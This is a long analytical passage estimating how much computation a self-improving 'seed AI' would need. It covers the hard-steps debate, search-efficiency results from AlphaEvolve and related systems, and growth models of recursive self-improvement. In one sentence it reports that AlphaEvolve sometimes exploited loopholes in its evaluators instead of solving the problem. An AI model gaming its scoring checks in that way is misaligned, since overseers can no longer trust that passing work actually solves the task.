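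The published figures don't fit the stated assumptions. If two transitions each take at most 10^10 billion years on average, the chance of completing both in 5.2 billion years can't be lower than about 10^-19. Yet the paper gives a 32% probability that this chance is below 10^-24. The figures would fit an upper limit near 10^23 billion years, which could come from confusing natural and base-ten logarithms. With the stated limit, a rough recalculation for four transitions puts the middle estimate of the chance near 10^-18. Intelligence would still be very rare, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that how rare depends mostly on the chosen limit.

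*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It reviews the geological and biological evidence on five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

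A step may also have been taken only once because the first lineage to take it filled the niche, or changed the planet so that no other could follow. Or other lineages may have taken the step and died out. For example, complex cells have turned free-living bacteria into photosynthetic organelles at least twice, although biologists long thought it had happened only once. The later case, about 100 million years ago, involved different bacteria and an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognized this second case.

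Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of people to the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of today's level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. On this view, each step came fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any single step might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between steps are similar in length to one another and to the time the Earth has left, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also asks what other than hard steps could explain why we see no other civilizations in the universe.

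The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, and with five of them the standard deviation of the gaps should be about 85% of the mean. Mills and colleagues put the mean at 0.84 billion years and the standard deviation at 0.2 to 0.4 billion, less than half the mean. The gaps are therefore more regular than hard steps would usually produce, though there are too few of them to conclude much. The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is better evidence for Hanson, because the slow rise of oxygen does not obviously explain why it would match the other gaps.

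The dispute matters less for a computer search than for astronomy. If Mills and colleagues are right, a planet with Earth's starting conditions would probably produce intelligence, and engineers wouldn't have to wait for oxygen to build up.

### Hard for evolution and hard for engineers

Even if evolution was very lucky, engineers may not need the same luck. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization to produce. Yudkowsky imagines a hard step that made mice rarer by a factor of 10^50 and argues that an engineer might still take it easily. He adds that a problem evolution solves in 10^100 tries "still can't be that hard in an absolute sense", because evolution is so stupid.

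Intelligence may not help with a step that evolution needed luck to pass. A random password of 332 binary digits takes about 10^100 guesses to find, and a clever guesser does no better than a stupid one, because a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Intelligence helps when failures are informative or when a designer can skip stages, as with the wheel. Nobody knows whether a hard step in the evolution of brains would be more like the password or the wheel.

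Even in the worst case, engineers have the advantage that the solution already exists. If they couldn't work out how to get past the intelligence of a lizard, they could study the brains of mice. This might take a long time, but they wouldn't need to be as lucky as evolution was.

### Setting n

Because C starts with the first neurons, n should cover only the luck evolution had after that. Using the recalculation's 10^-18 in the formula would raise the required gain to 2 × 10^32, but much of that increase would account for luck in evolving cells and sexual reproduction, which engineers don't need.

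Under SIA, n = 1 is a reasonable value. A cautious estimate might use 1,000, because SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving somewhat rarely, though no calculation supports that exact figure.

Under SSA, n is again about 1 unless there was a hard step after neurons appeared. If there was, n is roughly the step's expected waiting time divided by the 0.6 billion years of animal life that C covers. Nobody knows the waiting time, but if every order of magnitude from 1 to 10^10 billion years is equally likely, the median is 10^5 billion years, which makes n about 1.7 × 10^5.

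| Assumption | n | Required gain |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, or SSA with no hard step after neurons | 1 | 2 × 10^14 |
| SIA, cautious value | 1,000 | 2 × 10^17 |
| SSA, one hard step, middle waiting time | 1.7 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^19 |
| SSA, one hard step, longest waiting time | 1.7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^24 |

Averaging these cases would be misleading. If the last one had a 10% probability and n were otherwise 1, the average n would be 1.7 billion, which is far from the truth in either case. The running calculation keeps n at 1 because convergent evolution and the timing evidence both count against most kinds of late luck. Anyone who thinks human intelligence needed a lucky breakthrough would use 3 × 10^19 instead.

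Two cautions apply to n = 1. First, the common ancestor's brain may have been lucky in a way nobody has noticed. A simulation that starts with realistic copies of early nervous systems would inherit that luck, but one that starts with simplified neurons might not. Second, with the low estimate of f, n would have to be higher to cover the lines of descent that f leaves out. The intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that more than one line might have worked, but it doesn't show how many.

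A large n raises the required gain only because the formula compares the project with a brute-force search that repeats evolution's lucky result. A way around a hard step can count either as a reduction in n or as part of the gain, but not both, as with f.

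## Estimating how much a smarter searcher saves

Even if Earth was not lucky, the required gain is 2 × 10^14. A project can supply part of that gain by choosing trials that are better than random mutations. Researchers have measured the saving from better choices only on problems far smaller than designing a mind, but their results show what the saving depends on.

### Quantity and quality of search

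Yudkowsky describes a search by how many designs it tries and how intelligently it chooses each one. Natural selection tried an enormous number of designs with no intelligence. By 2013, AI researchers had spent about sixty years trying comparatively few designs, chosen with much more intelligence. Automatic design programs quickly tried many designs but chose them far less well than people did. Neither the researchers nor the programs had set off an intelligence explosion.

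Many combinations of intelligence and amount of search remained untried. For example, a program might choose designs less well than a computer scientist but try many more of them, though still far fewer than evolution did. Yudkowsky calls the edge of what has been tried a frontier. A new search crosses it if no earlier search was at least as intelligent and tried at least as many designs.

Yudkowsky uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next crossing will start an explosion. If something has happened s times in m attempts, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1)/(m + 2) on the next attempt. No crossing has yet started an explosion, so s is 0, and the chance is 1 in 12 after 10 crossings and about 1% after 100. He concludes that the next crossing has much less than a 50% chance of starting an explosion, but that the chance of some crossing doing so over several decades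 is much higher.

For the longer period, the same rule gives a chance of j/(m + j + 1) that at least one of the next j crossings succeeds after m failures. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 crossings is therefore about 50%. The chance is close to 50% for any large number of past failures if the same number of crossings lies ahead. This result comes from the rule's starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely, not from anything known about AI. The rule also treats all crossings alike, although later ones combine more search with more intelligence and should have a better chance. It is a reasonable basis for not expecting an explosion from each new record, but it is a poor way to forecast a whole decade.

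### A hidden string of 1,000 bits

A small puzzle shows how much a smarter searcher can save. Someone has hidden a string of 1,000 ones and zeros, and after each guess tells you how many digits are right.

| Method | Answer after each guess | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | Either kind | 10^301 |
| Mutation with selection | Number right | 19,000 |
| Best possible mutation of one parent | Number right | 6,600 |
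| Testing each bit in turn | Number right | 1,001 |
| Any method | Number right | At least 100 |
| Any method | Only whether all are right | 5 × 10^300 |

Mutation with selection copies the current string, flips each bit with probability 1/1,000, and keeps the copy if its score is no lower. When k bits are still wrong, a copy has about a k/2,718 chance of correcting one of them and changing nothing else. The expected waits add up to roughly 2.718 × 1,000 × ln(1,000), or 19,000 tries, of which the last wrong bit takes about 2,700.

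Doerr, Doerr and Yang proved the limit for searches that mutate one parent and treat all positions alike in *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018). A simple algorithm reaches this limit by choosing how many bits to flip based on the current score. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), combining two parents can reduce the number of tries further, to at most a fixed multiple of the number of bits.

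Testing each bit in turn only requires remembering the last score. The searcher flips one bit, keeps the change if the score rises, undoes it if the score falls, and moves on to the next. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves that a similar method needs at most n + 1 tries for n bits. The minimum is 100 tries because each score has 1,001 possible values and so provides at most about ten of the 1,000 bits.

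The score therefore saves far more tries than intelligence does. Mutation with selection removes 297 of the 301 orders of magnitude because it keeps partial progress. Even unlimited intelligence could reduce the remaining 19,000 tries by a factor of only 190. This factor grows slowly with the length of the string, reaching about 1,300 for 10^8 bits, Kimura's figure for the design information gained since the Cambrian.

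If a searcher learns only whether the whole string is right, *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) gives an average of 2^999 + 0.5 tries for the best possible method. That is half the number for random guessing, because the searcher can avoid repeating guesses. As with the random password, intelligence doesn't help further unless the searcher already knows that some strings are more likely than others. For example, if the string is one of a million known passwords, a million tries are enough.

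Intelligence saves the most trials when a problem has structure that mutation can't use. Suppose a search has reached a string that improves only if 20 particular bits change together, and any smaller change makes it worse. At a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000 per bit, the chance of making all 20 changes in one copy is less than 1 in 10^60. A designer who can tell which 20 bits belong together has only 2^20 combinations to try, about a million. Making a freely rotating wheel is a problem of this kind.

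But evolution can't have needed many such jumps on its way to human intelligence, unless Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Small changes must have helped along most of its path, and the puzzle suggests that better choices save a much smaller factor when small changes help. A project that needs to save 14 orders of magnitude therefore has to look for shortcuts that evolution didn't take, use knowledge that wasn't available to evolution, or use far fewer resources for each test.

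### What random variation can learn

In 2007, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant presented a mathematical model of what evolution can achieve, which he published in a journal in 2009. In the model, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes it, an organism is a rule that gives a yes-or-no response to each situation. Mutation produces variants of the rule, and an organism's performance is how well its responses agree, on average, with those of an ideal rule. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any rule in the class using a number of variants and generations that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

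Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning. This learner can propose a pattern of responses and find out roughly how well it agrees with the ideal rule on average, but never sees the right answer in any single case. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that the proof covers both directions, so whatever is evolvable can be learned this way and vice versa. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the result to ideal rules that change over time.

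A learner restricted to average scores can need far more data than one given individual right answers. Parity rules are the standard example. A parity rule outputs yes if a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so every wrong guess gets the same score, however close it is to the right rule. With 1,000 bits, a learner given only average scores needs an astronomical number of them. A learner given individual right answers can treat each as an equation, and slightly more than 1,000 are usually enough to find the rule.

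Feldman's theorem supports the premise that a designer need never do worse than a blind search, at least for problems that fit the model, but it doesn't give the size of the gain. The theory separates problems whose difficulty grows as a power of their size from problems whose difficulty grows faster than any power, so a factor of 10^14 within the first group can easily make no difference to the classification. Feldman also built his mutation procedure from a learning algorithm, and nothing in the proof suggests that DNA copying errors are as useful as that procedure's mutations.

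### Gradients and random changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. Engineers mostly train such networks by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the network's error. A calculation called backpropagation finds how the error would change with each weight, and it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

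Random variation gets much less information from each run than gradient descent does, because each run gives it only one number, the score. In a network with d weights, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of the gradient, so matching one exact gradient should take something like d runs. For a billion weights, that suggests gradient descent has an advantage of up to nine orders of magnitude.

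Evolution strategies are a family of methods that estimate the gradient by averaging many random changes. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, the method adds random noise to the weights of a population of copies, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

**New weights = old weights + step size × average of (adjusted score × noise)**

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first success in using evolution strategies to fine-tune, or further train for a particular purpose, all the weights of language models with billions of them. Many researchers had thought this could not work for large language models. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes earlier results with evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, in areas including mathematical reasoning.

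These results would have been impossible if each useful step had needed a billion runs, so the factor of d greatly exaggerates the gradient's advantage in fine-tuning. This is probably because only a few directions matter once a model has learned most of what it needs. Gradients still matter in general, since gradient descent produced the models that evolution strategies then adjusted. Reinforcement learning is also easier for evolution strategies to compete with than ordinary gradient descent is, because it often gets only one reward for a whole answer.

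Some problems have no usable gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge their own knowledge, which requires comparing their answer to a question with their answer to a separate question about that knowledge. Standard backpropagation can't calculate a gradient across the two inputs, but an evolution strategy needs only the final score. Many AI design choices are similar. No derivative shows whether a different training method would work better, so engineers have to try it.

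### Language models that propose the mutations

Searches over programs provide the best evidence on intelligent mutation. In 2020 Google's AutoML-Zero mutated short programs at random and rediscovered simple neural networks. FunSearch (2023), from Google DeepMind, replaced random mutation with a language model that rewrote short functions. Its successor AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. The system shows a language model some earlier programs with their scores and asks for changes. It runs and scores each new program and stores the result, and good programs become the parents of later ones.

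*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system needs only thousands of proposals, while FunSearch used millions. Better language models improve AlphaEvolve's results, although FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. It also matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%.

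The comparison with FunSearch doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, because AlphaEvolve also has more information in its prompts, works on longer programs and can spend hours testing each one. Novikov and colleagues therefore removed parts of the system one at a time. On matrix multiplication, they got worse results for the same budget when they used only a small model, left out the background information, or started every attempt from the original program.

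Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared models more directly in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. On a problem in mathematical analysis, they ran 50 experiments with a cheap language model and 20 with one that cost about 15 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it cost less overall. The ratio of calls tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one of these the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But using only the best models sometimes did worse than adding a few suggestions from cheaper ones, perhaps because these added variety.

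*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number of trials in another way. It rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, balances good parents against seldom-used ones, and learns which of several language models suggests the best improvements. On the task of placing 26 circles in a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible, it beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. A mixture of models did better than one small model. It is less clear how much learning which model to use helps, because the paper calls the improvement over a fixed mixture significant in one place and slight in another.

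*CodeEvolve* (2025), a later open system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it does better than ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) extends AlphaEvolve to a new use, speeding up calculations on encrypted data. A programmer still writes the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

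Some of these searches have improved AI training. AlphaEvolve made an important part of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models also proposed the changes, so this is a small case of gains going back into the searcher. ShinkaEvolve looked for a better way to spread work evenly among the specialized parts of a language model. Each test required training a model with 556 million weights, so the search stopped after 30 iterations. The best formula it found also did better than a standard one in a model about five times as large.

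### A rough exchange rate

These comparisons suggest how many trials a better proposal can replace.

| Change in the search | Reduction in trials | What else affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| From simple local search to programs written by a language model | 10^3 to 10^6 | Each proposal takes far more computation |
| From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve | About 10^3 | Longer tests, longer programs and more information |
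| From earlier systems to ShinkaEvolve | 10 or more | One problem, with a different mix of models |
| From a cheap model to an expensive one | 2 | One fairly easy problem |

The last row is the cleanest comparison. A model 15 to 30 times as expensive halved the number of proposals, so each tenfold increase in price reduced the number by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8. At that rate, cutting the number of proposals by 14 orders of magnitude would take a model more than 10^50 times as expensive. Nobody should extrapolate the rate that far, but it does show that a stronger model adds little on a problem that a weaker one can already solve.

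The first row is an estimate by Georgiev and colleagues, not the result of a controlled experiment, and its trials also need careful counting. In its usual mode for these problems, AlphaEvolve proposes programs that search for solutions rather than the solutions themselves, and one such program may test millions of candidates in 100 seconds. If a run uses 1,000 proposals and each one tests a million candidates, it has made a billion trials. Counting only the proposals would greatly overestimate how much the language model saved.

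Fewer trials also save computation only if each trial doesn't become too expensive:

**Saving in computation = reduction in trials × old cost per trial / new cost per trial**

Suppose a language model uses 10^15 FLOP to propose one candidate, roughly what a model with 100 billion active weights uses to process 5,000 word fragments. If a simple search spends 10^6 FLOP on each candidate, the language model still uses 1,000 times as much computation in total, even if it needs a million times fewer candidates. But if each test takes 10^18 FLOP, roughly what ShinkaEvolve's tests on AI training took, the proposal adds only 0.1% to the computation and nearly all of the millionfold saving remains. Intelligent proposals are therefore most useful when tests take a lot of computation, as they do in AI research.

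Expensive tests also mean that a project can afford very few of them. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 nematode lives, and a budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP buys the following:

| One trial | FLOP per trial | Trials in the budget | Reduction from 4 × 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nematode's life | 2.6 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^14 |
| A language model's proposal, with free testing | 10^15 | 5 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^18 |
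| A small training run | 10^18 | 5 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^21 |
| A training run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10^25 | 25 | 1.6 × 10^29 |

The required gain in computation is still 2 × 10^14 in every row. A training run is a much larger trial than a worm's life, because gradient descent does much searching of its own during the run. But a project that had to test every idea at GPT-4's scale could test only 25 ideas. Even ShinkaEvolve used up to 150 evaluations to place 26 circles. In practice, engineers test ideas on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones.

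### Why a mind may be a different kind of problem

The systems work best when a score rises smoothly as a solution improves. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The search was faster and more successful when the score used the distances between cylinders instead of counting how many touched. Nobody has a comparably precise score for how close a program is to general intelligence. A poor substitute could also mislead the search, since AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators instead of solving the problem.

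People also contribute more than the number of trials suggests. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, it found only rather poor sets. When they told it that a much smaller set was possible, it immediately found better ones and eventually reached the size they had mentioned. AI engineers have a similar hint, because they know that human-level intelligence is possible, but they don't have a score to aim for.

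Preparing a problem took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google Cloud also tells users, in its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, to start from code that already works. AI researchers have working training programs, but these may be a poor starting point if a seed AI needs a very different design.

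Published results may also exaggerate the typical saving, because researchers choose problems that suit their methods. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve good at discoveries already within reach of existing mathematics, which often needed only the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They were judging a system built on the language models of 2025, and their conclusion may not hold for better models.

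Measuring on small problems could also underestimate the saving. The expensive model's advantage grew with difficulty, and a weak proposer may never solve a hard problem. Designing a mind could require many steps like the 20-bit change, which mutation almost never finds but an engineer with the right idea can test at once. We can't tell from easy problems how often this would happen.

### Comparison with the required gain

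Using a language model to propose candidates saves a factor of 10^3 to 10^6, and choosing parents better and rejecting near-duplicates can save another factor of 10. The first figure already describes AlphaEvolve, so the improvement from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve should not be counted again. The simple searches in the comparison score every candidate reliably, whereas survival under natural selection depends partly on luck. Removing the effects of that luck could save another factor of 10 to 10^3. Together these give a saving of 10^5 to 10^10, if testing takes most of the computation and results from small problems carry over.

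| Case | Required gain | Left after saving 10^5 | Left after saving 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^4 | None |
| Middle | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^4 |
| High | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Middle, with one hard step after neurons | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^9 |

Better proposals alone are enough only in the low case, and only at the top of their range. In the middle case, the project needs a further factor of 20,000 to two billion. Gradient descent is the most likely source. Its theoretical advantage in a network with a billion weights is about 10^9, which would cover nearly all of that range. The actual advantage could be much smaller, as the fine-tuning results suggest, and it applies only to what a network can learn by adjusting its weights. If the main difficulty is choosing what kind of network to train and how, most of the missing factor has to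 come from the designers' ideas.

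## Finding the lowest ability at which improvement sustains itself

The missing factor is 20,000 to two billion if the designers search all the way to a human-level design. A seed AI could take over earlier, because it only has to be good enough to continue the work.

### Stopping partway along evolution's path

Natural selection couldn't use *Homo erectus* to choose the next changes to DNA. A few products of evolution, such as sex, did improve how it worked, but they were simple on an absolute scale. *Read the Sequences* compares them to ideas that a good programmer would have within ten minutes of starting on the problem.

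People can't apply their discoveries to their own brains either. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, could not rewrite his brain to follow it.

An AI could use each improvement when searching for the next one. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an AI might not need much more intelligence than natural selection to build something significantly better than itself. The better system would then apply more intelligence to building its own successor.

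However, stopping early on evolution's own path would save little computation. Our ancestors reached the level of a mouse about 50 million years ago, so if C built up evenly over 600 million years, a project that stopped at that level would save 8% of it, and the required gain would fall from 2 × 10^14 to 1.8 × 10^14. Reducing C tenfold would require stopping about 540 million years ago, at the start of the Cambrian period. A large saving has to come from a system that evolution never produced, one that is good at designing AI but poor at most of what animals do. C doesn't measure how much search it would take to find such a system.

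### The pile in Chicago

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago, to explain what makes a process self-sustaining. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which either split other atoms or escape. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding bricks raised k, because each neutron then passed more uranium on its way out.

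The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team kept k below 1 with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they pulled one rod out in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After they pulled the rod a final twelve inches, the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At that point k was 1.0006.

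When k is below 1 and new neutrons keep arriving from outside, the total levels off at 1/(1 − k) times what the outside supply would provide alone. That is twice as much for k = 0.5, ten times for 0.9 and a hundred times for 0.99. The same formula applies to AI if k is the further improvement that one unit of self-improvement leads to. An AI with k = 0.9 would improve ten times as much as it would from its programmers' work alone, but its progress would die away if the programmers left. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't show that a system sustains its own improvement.

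The speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile were delayed because they came from the later breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's gains can also be quick, such as changes to its own code, or slow, such as new chips that a factory has to make. If it needs the slow gains to keep k above 1, its growth will be slow too.

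Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain needs exponentially more work, so w units of work return only log(w). If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.91, and adding that return to the original work raises the result only to 6.915. Even a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth its cost, because people would already have made the easy discoveries.
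- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth gradually, as one part of a world economy in which no single system contributes much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double in between a month and a year.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, counting only quick gains).** Yudkowsky expects this outcome. He points to the hominid record, and to the fact that all human progress so far has come without faster brains.

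He offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence. It also differs from AI because a neutron is used up when it splits a uranium atom, whereas an AI can keep working after it makes an improvement. Its gains may therefore keep shrinking without ever stopping. The fizzle calculation leaves this out because it starts with a fixed amount of work.

### Four thresholds

| Threshold | What has to happen |
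|---|---|
| One successful self-modification | A system makes a change that improves itself or its successor |
| Gains that continue | Improved versions keep finding further improvements, however slowly |
| Gains that accelerate | The percentage rate of improvement rises although the numbers of people and chips stay fixed |
| Gains without human help | The system does all the work of improving itself |

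People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. METR (2026), a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, and still others require full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it improves itself recursively.

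*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the phrase as a technical term for this reason. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computers. This doesn't require full automation, because a fixed number of people can still do part of the work. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, because further ideas may become too hard to find or some other input may run short. Good didn't consider these limits when he went straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion.

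A seed AI, as defined here, only needs to keep improving. People can keep helping it, as long as its improvement doesn't depend on a growing number of them. This threshold is lower than the one in most arguments about an intelligence explosion, so an estimate of one doesn't apply to the other.

### From a compiler to Good's machine

An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. It can improve itself once by translating its own source code, which produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler makes exactly the same choices as the old one, so a second round gains nothing.

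Genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm, have designed useful radio antennas, and some improved versions are orders of magnitude faster than the simplest kind. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that genetic algorithms were still far from being able to design a brain like a spider's with any reasonable amount of computing.

A mouse has much more general intelligence than a compiler, but Yudkowsky suggests that mice would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice. The same may be true of AI. Human programmers would then have to supply nearly all the improvement until the system could do computer science about as well as they can, and self-improvement could not start early, at a low level of ability.

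Special skills could lower the threshold. Yudkowsky's fast *erectus*-level programmer, for example, could take over the work of improvement long before it matched people at everything else.

The next marker is what Yudkowsky calls a "fast parallel von Neumann". This AI would have von Neumann's ability and explore computer science further, and along more lines at once, than all earlier AI designers. If it couldn't build anything better than itself, he argues, people couldn't either. He therefore treats it as a practical upper limit on the ability needed to start an intelligence explosion, assuming one is possible. The comparison with people is convincing, but it doesn't show that gains would accelerate. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run, and a thousand copies of the AI might have to share the same computers.

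Good's ultraintelligent machine is well above this minimum, because it has to surpass people at every intellectual activity. An AI can be excellent at computer science without being good at charming people.

Yudkowsky's median estimate in 2013 was that an intelligence explosion needs much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than a fast parallel von Neumann. He admitted he based this mostly on ignorance. The range seemed wide to him, so he thought the true value was unlikely to lie very close to either end.

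That reasoning is weak, because how wide the range looks depends on the scale. The interval between a mouse and a person fits into the last 8% of the range when measured by the computation of nervous systems, but contains nearly all of it when measured by skill at AI design. His estimate also leaves out projects that require an AI to prove that each change to itself preserves its goals before making the change. An AI in such a project would need to know more computer science before it could begin.

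### How gains compound

A simple growth model shows what happens after a seed AI starts work. Let A be its software level, meaning how efficiently it turns computation into ability. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The model assumes that research effort is proportional to A, as it would be if software that is twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then:

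**Growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)**

**Length of each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the one before**

The second formula comes from dividing effort by speed. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. With r = 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times the effort, so it takes 1.35 times as long. With r = 1.4, it needs 1.64 times the effort and takes 0.82 times as long.

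A value of r below 1 therefore means that growth slows but does not halt, and whether it counts as slowing depends on the measure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) distinguishes relative growth, measured as a percentage, from absolute growth, measured in units. In the model, when r is between 0.5 and 1, software improves by more units each month than the month before, but by a smaller percentage. At exactly 0.5, the software level rises in a straight line. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because adding agents and computing power also adds friction and repetition.

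The model can be applied to the factor still missing from the running calculation. A factor of 20,000 is about 14 doublings of A, and a factor of two billion is about 31. Suppose that a seed AI takes three months over the first doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| r | Time to gain a factor of 20,000 | Time to gain a factor of two billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 years | 7,000 years |
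| 1.0 | 3.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

With r = 1.4, the size of the missing factor hardly matters, because the later doublings take almost no time. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into 17 months, so the model must break down at some point. With r = 0.7, the gains continue and the system technically counts as a seed AI, but it could be useless to the people who built it. They would still have to find most of the missing factor themselves.

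### Measuring r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly increase for both, which gives r = 1, the boundary between slowing and accelerating growth.

That result could easily change. Other estimates of software progress range from 1.5 times a year for training small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates give an r of about 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort is just as hard to measure, since companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI assistants.

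Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found a similar spread. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all left a substantial probability that r is above 1 and a substantial probability that it is below. The number of published papers, a common measure of effort, misses ideas from other fields. They concluded that experiments would settle more than further analysis of this data.

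Formal models can make such guesses look firmer than they are. A reader raised this objection to Davidson and Houlden's forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, pointing out that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence, because it assumes an extraordinary kind of growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad notes that fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model projected an infinite human population by 2026.

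His main reason for doubt is that research usually becomes less productive as people use up the easy discoveries. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, only because the industry increased its research effort enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problem is difficult no matter who works on it.

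But progress can accelerate even while research productivity falls. Moore's law gives about 21 doublings of chip capacity over those 43 years, while the eighteen-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, which makes r about 5. If effort had risen in proportion to capacity, progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement, but the AI's research effort compounds over the same rounds.

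His argument is stronger as a warning that r may fall. A value measured on today's easier problems may not hold for 14 more doublings, let alone 31. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely limit progress a short way beyond current knowledge, so how much they hinder a seed AI depends largely on how far it still has to improve.

### Waiting for experiments

Thorstad also points out that a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a research project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only ten times as fast.

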